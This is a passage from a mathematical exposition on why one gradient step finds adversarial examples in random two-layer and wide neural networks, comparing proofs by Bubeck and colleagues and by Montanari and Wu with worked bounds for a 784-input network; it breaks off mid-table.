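The remainder of 0.003 is for a step of length 1 in a direction chosen without knowledge of the weights. The linear term there is only about 0.71/28 = 0.025, so the error is 12 per cent. Along the gradient, a step of the same length has a linear term of 0.71, and 0.003 is less than half a per cent of that. But the gradient depends on the weights, which adds a systematic error of about θ/π times the linear term, or 0.008 here, as the analysis of very wide networks will show. The linear prediction for the gradient step is still right to within about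 1 or 2 per cent.

The same formulas give the typical figures for other step lengths, again with δ perpendicular to x and independent of the weights:

| Step length r | Units that switch | Gradient change | Remainder | Linear term in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.034 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 114 | 0.107 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 340 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 1,092 | 0.33 | 0.097 | 0.25 |

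The relative gradient change reaches one half at an angle of 22.5 degrees, or a step of 11.6. This is the largest change that the published proof by Bubeck and colleagues allows, and the step is far longer than the step of about 1 that usually flips the sign. Their first version set a stricter limit of one tenth, which the change already exceeds at r = 1, where it is 15 per cent. A proof with that limit could not cover this network at 784 dimensions, even though the network is close enough to linear for the attack to work.

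For a colour photograph with about 150,000 input numbers, a step of length 1 changes the gradient by about 0.029, or 4 per cent of its length, and leaves a remainder of 0.00006. These figures, like those in the table, don't depend on the width.

They are averages over random weights, however, and the width does affect how much individual networks vary around them. With ten hidden units and 784 inputs, a step of length 1 switches no unit in 89 per cent of random networks, so the linear prediction is exact. In most of the remaining networks, one unit switches and changes the gradient by about 0.32. The mean squared change is 0.0114, the same as with 10,000 units, but at that larger width the gradient changes by close to 0.11 in nearly every network.

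All of this assumes that the perturbation δ doesn't depend on the weights. An adversary who has seen the weights could look for a δ that switches many units whose errors share a sign, and ruling out such a δ requires a bound that holds uniformly over all small perturbations. Deeper networks are harder to analyze because a switch in one layer also changes the inputs to the next.

### Many linear regions, one nearly constant gradient

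In the same example, the nearest switching boundary is about 0.0001 away by the earlier estimate of 1.25/k, and the step is about 8,000 times that distance. Along a straight line, each pre-activation is a linear function of the distance travelled, so each unit can switch at most once. A step that switches 114 units therefore passes through 115 linear regions.

The step crosses 114 switching hyperplanes, which is few compared with the number near x. The distance from x to each of the 10,000 hyperplanes is roughly the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, so about 6,800 of them pass within a distance of 1. The step crosses less than 2 per cent of these because it is nearly perpendicular to each hyperplane's weight vector, and therefore almost parallel to the hyperplane itself. Successive crossings along the step are about 0.009 apart on average, roughly 70 times the distance from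 x to the nearest hyperplane.

Hanin and Rolnick suggest that the distance to the nearest boundary is a heuristic lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, because two inputs in the same linear region are unlikely to be classified differently. The bound holds in this example but is very loose, since the sign change typically lies thousands of times farther away. As Sotoudeh and Thakur noted, near-linearity depends instead on how much the gradient differs between the regions that the step crosses.

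A single boundary can destroy it, as in the two-input example from the previous section. In the random network, the perturbation crosses 114 boundaries, and at each one the gradient moves by about 1/√k = 0.01 in a new random direction. Because this is a random walk, after 114 steps the gradient has typically moved √114 × 0.01 = 0.107 from its starting point, rather than the 1.14 it would have moved if every step pointed the same way.

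*Knots in random neural networks* (Chen, Gamst and Walker, 2018) proves a precise version of this for networks with one number as input. The graph of such a network is made of straight pieces joined at "knots", where a unit switches on or off. The slope changes by a random amount at each knot, so it follows a random walk, and the output is the running sum of that walk, with steps of varying length. In the paper's plots of networks with 1,000 units, nearly every pixel column contains a knot, but the curves still look smooth.

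The result of Chen and colleagues also applies to the high-dimensional network, because restricting that network to the line through x and x+δ leaves a network with one input, the distance along the line. Its biases are the numbers w_l·x. When δ is perpendicular to x, these biases are independent of the weights along the line, which is the Gaussian case that Chen and colleagues work out. The knots then follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails, whose width is √d in the scaling used here. The share of knots between 0 and r is arctan(r/√d)/π, which is again θ/π.

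The random walk also explains why the remainder is so much smaller than the gradient change. Only the component of the gradient along the step affects the output. This component changes by |w_l·δ|/√k at each crossing, typically 0.0005, so after 114 crossings the slope along the step has drifted by only about 0.0054. The rest of the gradient change is perpendicular to the step. The drift also builds up gradually, and each change in slope affects only the part of the step still to come. When the boundaries are dense, the slope behaves like Brownian motion, and integrating it along the step gives the final drift divided by √3, or 0.0031, which agrees with the variance formula. The general inequality from the previous section, which multiplies the step length by the gradient change, gives a bound of 0.107 here, about 34 times the typical error.

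Parhi and colleagues derive the 3/2 power differently. They treat a random network with one hidden layer as the solution of a differential equation driven by isolated random impulses, one for each hidden unit. They then subtract a linear function so that the output and its gradient vanish at the origin, which leaves the remainder with the origin in place of x. They prove that this remainder is statistically self-similar with exponent 3/2, so multiplying all distances by c multiplies its typical size by c^(3/2). Their networks have biases that spread the switching hyperplanes evenly through space, so the law holds at every distance. Without biases, the hyperplanes all pass through the origin, and the law holds only while r is much smaller than √d.

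The linear approximation therefore doesn't require a smooth activation function. Montanari and Wu make the same point about their own theorem, which covers activation functions whose slope jumps.

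## Bounding the error when the perturbation depends on the weights

A gradient step depends on the weights, so the formulas for a fixed δ don't strictly apply to it. When the input moves to x + η∇f(x), the other units' weight vectors change an active unit's pre-activation by a random amount, as before, but the unit's own weight vector also contributes η a_l‖w_l‖²/√k. In the example with 784 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, a gradient step of length 1 has |η| = 1.4. The random amount then has a standard deviation of 0.036, and the unit's own contribution is about 0.014. The formulas leave out this moderate bias, so they can't be used to prove anything about the gradient step.

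A fixed δ of length 1 switches only 114 units on average, but an adversary who knows the weights can switch 430 with a slightly shorter δ. The 430 pre-activations closest to zero at x are all below about 0.054 in absolute value. Bringing them all to zero means solving 430 linear equations in 784 unknowns. The squares of these pre-activations add up to about 0.42, and overlaps among the weight vectors raise the squared length of the shortest solution to about 0.93. That solution has length about 0.96, and making it slightly longer switches all 430 units.

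Bubeck and colleagues deal with both problems by proving a uniform bound. With high probability over the weights, the gradient change is small for every δ of length up to R at once. The gradient step is one of these δ, so the bound covers it even though it depends on the weights. Only the input x must still be chosen before the weights.

### A net and a union bound

The length of a vector h is the largest value of v·h over all unit vectors v. The largest gradient change within distance R of x is therefore the maximum of

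Φ(v, δ) = (1/√k) Σ a_l (w_l·v) (s_l(x) − s_l(x+δ))

over all unit vectors v and all δ of length up to R. Here s_l(x) is the slope of the activation function at unit l's pre-activation, which for a ReLU is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't.

For one fixed pair (v, δ), this is a sum of k independent terms with random signs, and Bernstein's inequality bounds it. But the bound must hold for infinitely many pairs at once. The usual remedy is a net, a finite set of points such that every point of the region is within a small distance ε of one of them. One proves the bound at each net point, then shows that Φ changes little within distance ε of it.

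Nets in high dimensions need a very large number of points. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) quotes the standard estimate that (1 + 2/ε)^d points are enough to form an ε-net of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. With d = 784 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^1037 points. The proof by Bubeck and colleagues needs a net of up to (10R/ε)^(2d) pairs (v, δ).

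By the union bound, the probability of a failure somewhere on the net is at most the number of pairs times the failure probability γ at one pair, so γ must be extremely small. Bernstein's inequality still keeps the error bound small enough, because its main term grows only as the square root of log(1/γ). The logarithm of the number of pairs is 2d log(10R/ε), and its square root is √d times a slowly growing factor.

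The factor √d is harmless because it is needed even for a single δ. A fixed v is nearly perpendicular to the gradient change, so Φ(v, δ) is typically smaller than the length of that change by a factor of √d, and maximising over v recovers the full length. Including every δ as well only raises the exponent from d to 2d. The bound for all perturbations is therefore larger than the bound for one by little more than a logarithmic factor, as long as the main term of Bernstein's inequality dominates.

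### Smooth activation functions

The argument is simplest when the activation function ψ is smooth and its slope changes at a rate of at most L. (An example is log(1 + e^t), a ReLU with a rounded corner, for which L = 1/4.) The network then has a second derivative, which along a unit vector u equals

(1/√k) Σ a_l (w_l·u)² ψ″(w_l·x)

Each (w_l·u)² averages 1/d, and the random signs keep the whole sum at order 1/d. Maximising over u multiplies this by a factor of √d, as it did for v. The second derivative in any direction is therefore at most of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so the gradient changes by at most about R/√d over a distance R. This change is small when R is much smaller than the length of the input.

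The formal proof works with Φ directly, using Bernstein's inequality to bound it by about (4RL/d)√log(1/γ) at a fixed pair in a wide network. Between net points, Φ changes by at most about RL√k times the distance, so Bubeck and colleagues use a spacing of 1/k, which leaves an error of about RL/√k. Together, these give a uniform bound on the gradient change of order RL(1/√d + 1/√k), again up to logarithms.

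With the bounds on the output and on the gradient's length, this proves their Theorem 1. Let ψ be non-constant, with a bounded slope and a bounded rate of change of the slope, and let γ be the failure probability one is willing to accept. Suppose that

- k is at least C₁ log³(1/γ), and
- d is at least C₂ log(k/γ) log(1/γ),

where the constants depend only on ψ. Then with probability at least 1 − γ, a single gradient step flips the sign of the output, and its length is at most a constant times √log(1/γ).

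The lower limit on the width k doesn't depend on d, so the theorem covers narrow networks as well as wide ones. The upper limit is that k must be subexponential in d, meaning that log k must be much smaller than d. This limit arises because the estimate of how fast Φ varies grows with √k, so wider networks need finer nets, and log k enters through the number of net points. Bubeck and colleagues call this estimate naive and think a better one might remove the upper limit for smooth activations.

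### Three distance scales for the ReLU

For a ReLU network, the step from the net to its surroundings fails as it stands. Φ jumps whenever x+δ crosses a switching hyperplane, however short the move, so no constant limits its change per unit of distance. Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three ranges of distance from x:

- At the macroscopic scale, δ is about as long as the input, √d. The output can behave in complicated ways here, and the gradient at x is no guide to it.
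- At the mesoscopic scale, δ is much shorter than √d, and the network is nearly linear. The adversarial step, with a length of order 1, belongs here.
- At the microscopic scale, δ is much shorter than 1, and the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient need separate treatment.

The linear prediction of the network's output is most accurate at the microscopic scale. The difficulty at this scale comes from the method of proof, which must extend the bound on Φ across the microscopic gaps between net points.

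At a fixed pair, the proof uses the fact that few units switch. Let p = 2R√(log(d)/d), a rounded-up form of the crude estimate of the switching probability from the previous section. Bernstein's inequality then limits Φ(v, δ) to at most

2 p^(1/4) √(log(1/γ)/d) + 2 log(1/γ)/√(dk)

The first term comes from the switching probability. The second accounts for rare, unusually large summands and matters only when log(1/γ) is large compared with k. It is negligible at a single pair but not on a net, because log(1/γ) there is of order d log k.

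### Switches inside a tiny ball

To cover the points between net points, Bubeck and colleagues choose a very fine net, with spacing ε = R^(−4/3) k^(−4). For R = 1 and k = 10,000, that is 10⁻¹⁶. A unit can switch within distance ε of a net point only if its pre-activation at that point is within about ε of zero, which has probability at most about 2ε. The expected number of such units around any one net point is about 2 × 10⁻¹², so in almost every ball of radius ε around a net point, no unit switches.

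The proof still has to allow for nearly 4d switches, because the net has so many points that unusually many units can switch around some of them. The probability that s or more units can switch around a given net point is at most about (2kε)^s, and there are up to (10R/ε)^(2d) points. Each extra unit adds a factor of ε to the probability, while the number of points contributes ε^(−2d), so the product of the two bounds becomes small only once s exceeds 2d. With s = 4d, the product is at most (26/√k)^(4d), which is at most 2^(−4d) if k is at least 52² = 2,704. With high probability, fewer than 4d units can switch in any one of the tiny balls.

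A finer net would not reduce this number much below d. The switching hyperplanes all pass through the origin, and d − 1 of them generally intersect in a line. All d − 1 units switch within any ball around a point on that line, however small. The 430 hyperplanes in the opening example likewise meet at a point less than 1 away from x.

So small a set of units can't change the gradient much if the network is wide. A fixed set of m units contributes a vector of length about √(m/k). There are at most k^(4d) sets of up to 4d units, so another union bound costs a factor of order √log k, and every such set contributes at most about

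9 √(d/k) √log(4k)

Bubeck and colleagues apply this once to the units that switch on and once to those that switch off, so the error from filling the gaps is of order √(d/k), up to logarithmic factors.

### Theorem 2 and the origin of its conditions

Adding the bound on the net to the error in the gaps gives the uniform bound for ReLU networks, which is Lemma 11 in the first version of the paper and Proposition 4 in the published one. For R between 1 and √d/2, and k at least 2,704, the gradient change within distance R of x is with high probability at most

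20 (R log²(Rk) √(log(d)/d))^(1/4) + 40 √(d/k) log(Rk)

Theorem 2 follows in the same way as Theorem 1. In the first version, it states that a single gradient step flips the sign with probability at least 1 − γ if

- k is at least C₁ d log²(d), and
- d/log(d) is at least C₂ log⁴(k) log(1/γ).

The step's length is again at most a constant times √log(1/γ).

The lower limit on the width makes the second term of the bound small. That term comes from the units that can switch between net points and from the rare large terms in Bernstein's inequality. Both contributions are of order √(d/k) up to logarithms, so they are small only if there are more hidden units than inputs.

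The first term is small only if log⁴(k) is much less than d/log(d), which sets the upper limit on the width k. Ignoring the log(d) factor, log k must be below d^(1/4). Bubeck and colleagues summarise the condition as a width well below exp(d^0.24).

The exponent comes from one loose inequality. The variance of a term in Φ is the average of (w_l·v)² over all units, with units that don't switch counted as zero. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate (w_l·v)² from the event of a switch, which replaces the switching probability by its square root in the variance and so puts its fourth root in the bound. In the exact calculation for a fixed δ, the variance contains the probability itself, so the gradient change contains only its square root. If a square root could replace the fourth root here, the condition would be that log k is well below √d. Bubeck and colleagues say that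 a modified proof allows widths up to exp(d^ρ) for any ρ below 1/2, which fits this calculation.

### Networks with about as many units as inputs

Daniely and Schacham had covered widths much smaller than d, using many small gradient steps instead of one. The first version of Theorem 2 therefore left a range of widths around k = d uncovered. Bubeck and colleagues covered this range in the published version with a second argument that does not require a net over the perturbations.

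To switch unit l, δ must move its pre-activation by at least |w_l·x|. The squares of all k movements add up to at most ‖W‖²‖δ‖², where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix of first-layer weights stretches any vector. At most 2k/log³(d) units have pre-activations smaller than 1/log³(d) in magnitude, and the bound allows for all of them switching. Every other unit that switches adds at least 1/log⁶(d) to the sum of squares, which limits how many can switch. In total, no δ within the permitted radius can switch more than 300k/log³(d) units, and the gradient changes by at most 60/log(d).

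For a fixed failure probability, the published theorem lowers the required width from order d log²(d) to order log⁶(d). The printed proof doesn't quite establish this, because the gradient step needs a radius of order 1, and the permitted radius, √k/log⁶(d), is at least 1 only when k exceeds log¹²(d).

This is a flaw in the choice of threshold, and one can avoid it by using no threshold. If m units switch, the squares of their pre-activations add up to at least as much as those of the m smallest, about (π/6)m³/k². Comparing this with the budget gives

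m ≤ (6k²R²‖W‖²/π)^(1/3), approximately

and the gradient change is at most ‖W‖√(m/k). For a Gaussian matrix of this kind, ‖W‖ is close to 1 + √(k/d). The resulting bound tends to zero for every width that grows with d but more slowly than d^(4/3), which covers the whole range in question.

### The bound at 784 inputs and 10,000 units

For the network in the running example, with R = 1, the first term of Lemma 11 is 33 and the second is 103. The lemma guarantees that the gradient changes by at most 137, but the gradient's length is only 0.71. The single-step argument needs a change smaller than 0.71, so the theorem gives no information about this network.

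A trivial bound is much better at this size. Even if every unit switched, the gradient could change by no more than ‖W‖, about 4.6 here. The bound for smooth activations doesn't help at this size either. It is about 3.6 with L = 1 and a failure probability of 1 per cent.

The terms of the ReLU proof, before the final simplification, show where the loss occurs:

- The allowance for rare large terms in Bernstein's inequality contributes 52. The union bound calls for a failure probability of about e^(−72,000) at each pair, from a sum of only 10,000 terms. At that level the rare large terms outweigh the typical ones.
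- Filling the gaps contributes 18. The limit of 4d switches is 3,136 units, or 31 per cent of the layer. A typical set of that size already contributes a vector of length 0.56, and the union bound over all such sets does the rest.
- The main term of Bernstein's inequality contributes 13, compared with an exact gradient change of 0.107 for a fixed δ. A factor of 12 comes from overestimating the variance, through the crude switching probability and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The net accounts for the remaining factor of 10.

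These add up to about 82, and rounding the constants to convenient values raises the total to 137.

Changing the width doesn't make the bound useful, because at 784 inputs the first term alone is at least 31 for every width the lemma allows. The published proof requires the lemma's bound to be less than half the gradient's length, which for R = 1 happens only when d exceeds 10²³. Theorem 2 proves that the gradient change tends to zero in the limit of large dimensions, but its constants give no useful bound for networks that anyone could build. Experiments by Bubeck and colleagues show that the attack works on far smaller networks.

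The budget argument comes closer. Without a threshold, it shows that no δ of length 1 can switch more than about 1,600 of the 10,000 units or change the gradient by more than 1.8. The adversary who switches 430 units gives a lower bound, changing the gradient by about 0.21, twice the figure for a fixed δ. The largest change over all perturbations of length 1 therefore lies between about 0.21 and 1.8. The steady-gradient premise holds comfortably if that maximum is near the lower end, but fails at this size if it is near the upper end. In that case, the gradient step must succeed because its direction is more ordinary than the worst one.

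The same calculation gives a useful bound at larger, realistic input sizes, at least when the layer is narrower than the input. For a colour photograph with about 150,000 input numbers and a network of 10,000 hidden units, it limits the number of switches to about 670 and the gradient change to 0.33, less than half the gradient's length, for all perturbations of length 1 simultaneously. Repeating it with R = 3 shows that a gradient step of length about 3 is certain to flip a typical output of 0.7, compared with the length of 1 predicted by the linear approximation. These figures use typical values for ‖W‖ and for the smallest pre-activations, both of which vary little between networks of this size.

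### The gradient at one input and the steepest slope anywhere

Uniform bounds also appear in work on the Lipschitz constant of a network, which is the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)|/‖x − y‖ over all pairs of inputs. For a ReLU network, this equals the greatest length of the gradient over all inputs. It can be larger than the gradient's length at an input chosen before the weights, because an adversary who knows the weights can search all inputs for the steepest slope.

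Geuchen and colleagues prove that, with one hidden layer, the two quantities are of the same order at any width with high probability. Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is 1/8 in the scaling used here, and they don't specify the constant in their upper bound. The upper bound is hard to prove for wide networks because the crude bound ‖W‖ grows as √(k/d) when k is much larger than d, and only the random signs a_l keep the steepest slope from growing with it. Their theorem allows any distribution of biases, provided the biases are independent of the weights.

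In deeper networks, the Lipschitz constant grows slightly with depth relative to the gradient's length at a fixed input. Dirksen and colleagues study networks with N units in each of L hidden layers, scaled so that signals keep their average squared length from layer to layer. At a fixed input, the gradient's length is of order √d in their scaling, whatever the depth, provided N is at least of order L² log(eL). For networks without biases, the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest gradient length over all inputs, is of order √(d log(eL)), provided N is at least of order dL⁶ log(eL). It is therefore larger by a factor of order √log(eL). The value of √log(eL) is 1.8 for ten hidden layers and 2.4 for a hundred, though unspecified constants multiply both the gradient's length and the Lipschitz constant.

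Their upper bound improved on earlier ones, including Geuchen and colleagues' bound for deep networks, which grew exponentially with depth and also with the logarithm of the width. Part of the improvement comes from counting the switches between nearby inputs, whereas the earlier proof counted all the activation patterns a network could produce.

A bounded Lipschitz constant limits how far any perturbation can move the output, but it doesn't show that the network is nearly linear. The function |t| has Lipschitz constant 1, yet its slope jumps from -1 to 1 at zero. If all gradients have length at most M, two of them can still differ by 2M, and the single-step argument needs a difference much smaller than the gradient. The uniform bound of Bubeck and colleagues guarantees such a small difference near one fixed input, but doesn't cover gradients farther away.

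Both papers use Dudley's inequality for their Lipschitz estimates, and it may also improve the uniform bound. It replaces the single net with a sequence of nets, each finer than the last. A single net fine enough for the smallest gaps has a very large number of points, and the union bound has to control the full size of Φ at all of them. With a sequence of nets, the union bound for each finer net only has to control the small change in Φ from the previous net, so the finest nets add little to the total.

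For one hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues remove the width k from the estimate by measuring the difference between two activation patterns as the share of units in which they differ. Each unit's state depends only on which side of a hyperplane the input lies, so about (1/ε)^(Cd) patterns are enough to approximate all the others to accuracy ε, regardless of k. Here d is the dimension and C is a constant.

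Dirksen and colleagues also bound the number of switches for all pairs of inputs at once, which limits the adversary described at the start of this section. For a small fraction s, if k is at least of order (d/s) log(1/s), then with high probability every two inputs separated by an angle of less than about s/√log(1/s) differ in at most sk units. A fixed pair at angle θ differs in a fraction θ/π of the units, so in a sufficiently wide network an adversary can increase the number of switches by at most a factor of order √log(1/θ).

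For a step of length 1, "sufficiently wide" means k of order d^(3/2) or more, up to logarithms, with no upper limit. Combining this count with Dudley's inequality near a fixed x should give a uniform gradient change of order (R/√d)^(1/2), up to powers of log d, at every width above that level. This is the same rate as for a fixed perturbation. The limit of exp(d^0.24) on the width would then be an artifact of the single-net proof, and exponentially wide ReLU networks would be as close to linear as narrower ones.

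## Very wide networks: linearity along the gradient direction only

The uniform bound of Bubeck and colleagues is uninformative once the width k is exponential in the input dimension d. For smooth activation functions and large k, the bound on the gradient change within distance R is about 20RL√(log(k)/d). If k = e^(cd) for some constant c, this becomes 20RL√c, which doesn't shrink as d grows. The ReLU bound, which has a width limit of exp(d^0.24), even grows with d at such widths. Both results come from the increasingly fine nets that the proof needs, so they don't show that very wide networks are less linear. Bubeck and colleagues left the exponential case open, but suspected that it was qualitatively different from the moderate-width case, at least for ReLUs.

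### The Gaussian process limit

They expected exponentially wide networks to behave like networks of infinite width. If d stays fixed and k grows, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any finite set of fixed inputs jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and its mean and the covariance between each pair of outputs describe it completely. Here the mean is zero. For a ReLU network and two inputs of length √d separated by an angle θ, the covariance follows from Cho and Saul's formula:

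E[f(x)f(y)] = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π)

This is 1/2 when the inputs coincide, 0.16 when they are perpendicular and 0 when they are opposite. If the activation is instead a Hermite polynomial of degree p, the limit is a spherical p-spin glass, a model of disordered magnets already familiar from physics. Bubeck and colleagues point out that researchers had already found the same nearly linear behaviour in spin glasses at distances well below √d.

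*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the infinite-width limit to study random networks as Gaussian processes. Its main theorem gives a robustness guarantee for perturbations measured by the sum of their absolute coordinate changes. The proof establishes the guarantee for a broad class of Gaussian processes, then shows that infinitely wide random networks belong to that class.

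Theorists often use Gaussian processes as stand-ins for wide networks, and in some settings a network's performance on new data approaches that of its infinite-width limit once it has more parameters than training examples. If the upper limit on width were real, exponentially wide networks might resist gradient attacks that defeat narrower networks with similar performance. Montanari and Wu found this possibility puzzling, which gave them a further reason to study extreme widths, and their theorem rules it out.

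The Gaussian limit alone doesn't settle the question, because the central limit theorem applies to inputs fixed in advance, and the endpoint of a gradient step depends on the weights. The limit is also taken as k goes to infinity with d fixed, so it doesn't cover the case where both grow and k is, say, e^d.

### One direction instead of a whole ball

Montanari and Wu give up the steady-gradient premise and prove a weaker property:

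f(x + η∇f(x)) − f(x) ≈ η‖∇f(x)‖²

The network is nearly linear along its own gradient at x, for a step size |η| chosen in advance. This result does not cover other directions or how much the gradient itself changes.

The uniform property implies linearity along the gradient. It also sets a minimum length for every adversarial perturbation and covers adversaries who take several steps or search for a better direction than the gradient. Linearity along the gradient alone shows only that one particular attack works, and does not rule out another successful perturbation that is a hundred times shorter.

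Geuchen and colleagues' bound on the steepest slope holds at every width and excludes that possibility up to a constant factor. Together with Montanari and Wu's theorem, it shows that the gradient step is also the best possible attack, up to a constant factor, at exponential widths. Dirksen and colleagues' count of switching units, which has no upper limit on width, suggests that networks this wide are nearly linear in every other direction too.

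For a direction that doesn't depend on the weights, the exact variance formula already covers every width. The gradient does depend on them.

### Gaussian conditioning

Montanari and Wu overcome this dependence by tracking what the gradient step reveals about the weights. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the k weight vectors. The attack depends on W only through the k pre-activations w_l·x and the d coordinates of the gradient. In the running example, with 784 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, that is 10,784 numbers, while W has 7.84 million entries. The step therefore leaves nearly all the randomness in W unused.

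For Gaussian matrices this statement can be made exact. The proof fixes the known quantities in order:

1. Fix the pre-activations g_l = w_l·x. The parts p_l of the weight vectors perpendicular to x remain independent of them.
2. Fix the output weights a_l. Together with the pre-activations, they determine the coefficients b_l = a_l ψ′(g_l)/√k in the gradient ∇f(x) = Σ b_l w_l, where ψ′ is the slope of the activation function.
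3. Fix the perpendicular part of the gradient, Σ b_l p_l. This reveals one weighted combination of the vectors p_l. All combinations orthogonal to it remain independent of what is already known.

Replacing the undetermined part of W with a fresh Gaussian draw does not change the joint distribution of f(x) and the output after the step. This technique, called Gaussian conditioning, works because orthogonal projections of a Gaussian vector are independent, which is not true of most other distributions. Montanari and Wu expect it to help with other attacks, and they use it once per layer in their theorem on deeper networks.

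### Three small changes to each pre-activation

The step changes the pre-activation of unit l from g_l to g_l + η w_l·∇f(x). After conditioning, this becomes approximately

g_l′ = (1 − μ) g_l + (η/√k) a_l ψ′(g_l) + (r/√d) u_l

where r is the length of the step and the u_l are independent standard Gaussian variables.

The factor 1 − μ comes from the gradient's small component along x. For a ReLU network that component is f(x)x/d, and a step that lowers |f(x)| moves against it, so it shortens the input slightly and shrinks every pre-activation by the same fraction, μ = |ηf(x)|/d. With 784 inputs, an output of 0.7 and a step of length 1, the shrinkage is 0.13 per cent. (For other activation functions μ can be negative, but it is still of order 1/d.)

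The middle term comes from the unit's own output weight and is the contribution of about 0.014 that the formulas for a fixed δ omit. It is zero for an inactive ReLU, which doesn't contribute to the gradient.

The last term is noise from all the other weight vectors in the gradient. Its standard deviation is 0.036, the same as for a step unrelated to the weights.

The noise is the largest of the three changes to a typical unit, but the push does almost all the work. The output multiplies each unit's change by a_l/√k and adds up the results. The noise is independent of a_l, so its contributions mostly cancel and move the output by only a few hundredths. The push already contains a factor a_l, so multiplying by a_l again gives a_l², which is never negative. Summed over the active units, these contributions are

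(η/k) Σ a_l² ≈ η/2

For a step of length 1, this is a change of 0.71, which is the whole linear term. In a network with e^784 hidden units, the push on each would be only about e^(−392), but the total would be the same.

### Why the width drops out of the proof

To turn this into a formula for the output, Montanari and Wu average over the units and apply Stein's lemma, which states that E[Z h(Z)] = E[h′(Z)] for a standard Gaussian Z. The result is

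f(x + η∇f(x)) − f(x) ≈ η E[ψ′(g) ψ′(g′)]

Here g and g′ are a typical unit's pre-activations before and after the step. The linear prediction is η E[ψ′(g)²], which agrees with the actual change when most units have nearly the same slope before and after the step. Since g′ is close to g, this holds whenever ψ′ is continuous except at a negligible set of points, such as the kink of a ReLU.

The sizes of the shrinkage, the push and the noise also depend on the weights. Because these three numbers appear in every term of the sum, the central limit theorem doesn't apply directly. Montanari and Wu therefore prove that the theorem holds simultaneously for all small values of the three numbers.

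This bound is also uniform, but over a three-dimensional set, whereas the net of Bubeck and colleagues covers a set with about 2d dimensions. Covering all triples of size up to t to within a distance ε takes at most (1 + 4t/ε)³ points, whatever the width and the number of inputs. Gaussian conditioning removes the upper limit on width because it reduces the whole effect of the attack to three numbers.

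### The two theorems

Montanari and Wu draw the output weights a_l from a standard Gaussian instead of choosing +1 or −1. Their Theorem 2.1 assumes that the activation function is continuous and not constant, and that its slope exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than some power of |t|. The theorem covers ReLUs and also polynomials such as t³, which Bubeck and colleagues' theorem for smooth activations excludes because their slope is unbounded. The input is fixed and has length √d.

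Under these conditions, the step's length relative to the input is, with probability at least 1 − γ, at most

(C|η|/√d) (1 + log(1/γ)/√d) (1 + 1/√(kγ))

where C depends only on the activation function. As k and d both go to infinity, at any relative rates, there are step sizes for which the relative length tends to zero and the probability of a sign change tends to 1. These step sizes can grow as slowly as one likes. A single theorem thus covers networks much narrower than the input, networks of about the same width as the input, and networks of exponential width.

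The step sizes have to grow because a fixed |η| always fails to flip the sign of the output in some networks. For a ReLU network and a step of fixed length r, the proof shows that the success rate tends to the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is smaller than r in absolute value, which is 68 per cent for r = 1, 95 per cent for r = 2 and 99.7 per cent for r = 3. The adversary uses the sign of f(x) to choose the direction of the step but doesn't adjust its length to |f(x)|, so the attack fails on networks where |f(x)| is unusually large.

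Theorem 2.1 doesn't tell us how large d and k must be, because the version of the central limit theorem in its proof comes without an error estimate. Theorem 4.1 supplies one, provided that the activation function's slope is bounded by some L ≥ 1. For a small γ, the step size is of order √log(1/γ), the dimension must be at least of order log(1/γ)/γ, and the width need only be at least of order log²(1/γ). A further condition, that the average of ψ′(g)ψ′(g′) stays above half the average of ψ′(g)², always holds for ReLUs. The probability of failure is then at most

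3γ + C₀ (e^(−cd) + (ψ(0)⁴ + L⁴)/k + 2L(d^(−1/4) + k^(−1/4)))

with unspecified constants c and C₀. The fourth roots make this a slow rate, since halving the last term takes 16 times as many inputs and hidden units.

The constants in Theorem 4.1, like those of Bubeck and colleagues, rule out realistic networks. The theorem requires γ ≤ C₀e^(−9c), which for a ReLU network means |η| must be at least 29.4, whatever c and C₀ are. The remaining conditions then require at least 27 million inputs and 750,000 hidden units. A colour photograph with 150,000 input numbers is far too small. The step would also have length 21, although 1 to 3 is usually enough. For networks of ordinary size, the formula for the output change is more informative than either theorem.

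### Inputs of the wrong length

Montanari and Wu note that their proof works with little change for any input whose length is between two fixed multiples of √d. A condition like this is necessary for activation functions with a threshold, such as their example max(0, t − 1).

At the standard input length √d, about 16 per cent of these units are active. The output has a typical size of 0.27 and the gradient has a length of 0.40, so under the linear approximation a step of about 0.7 flips the sign of a typical output. This step is even shorter than for a ReLU network. If the input is a quarter as long, a unit is active only when a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 4, which has probability 0.00003. About three in four networks with 10,000 hidden units then have no active units. Their output and gradient are both zero, so there is no sign to flip and no gradient direction to follow.

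In the same situation, a ReLU network's output would fall to a quarter of its former value while its gradient stayed the same, so the adversary would need a step only a quarter as long.

In this example, a wide enough network will have some active units even at a short input. At a tenth of the standard length, the network would need about 10²³ hidden units for the expected number of active units to reach one.

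### The systematic error for ReLU networks

The formula of Montanari and Wu also shows how far the linear prediction is off. They don't work out the figure for ReLUs, but the calculation is short. For a ReLU, E[ψ′(g)ψ′(g′)] is the probability that a unit is active both before and after the step. In the wide limit the push on each unit vanishes, and g and g′ differ only through the shrinkage and the noise. They are then the pre-activations of a random unit at two inputs separated by the angle θ, and the probability that both are positive is (1 − θ/π)/2. The linear prediction corresponds to 1/2. Therefore

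actual change ≈ (1 − θ/π) × linear term

With 784 inputs, the gradient overestimates the change by 1.1 per cent at r = 1 and by 3.4 per cent at r = 3. If the linear prediction reaches zero at a distance of 1, the adversary needs a step about 1 per cent longer to flip the output.

The error arises because the noise switches off a fraction θ/π of the active units, which then stop passing their push on to the output. Units that switch on during the step don't compensate, because they were inactive at x and received no push. The error therefore always has the same sign, unlike the remainder for a fixed direction, which averages to zero.

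At finite width, the push also varies from unit to unit and switches off some additional units. With Gaussian output weights, the same formula replaces θ by a slightly larger angle φ, where, ignoring the shrinkage,

tan φ = r √(1/d + 2/k)

For 784 inputs, this gives the following average overestimates:

| Width k | Step of length 1 | Step of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6% | 13% |
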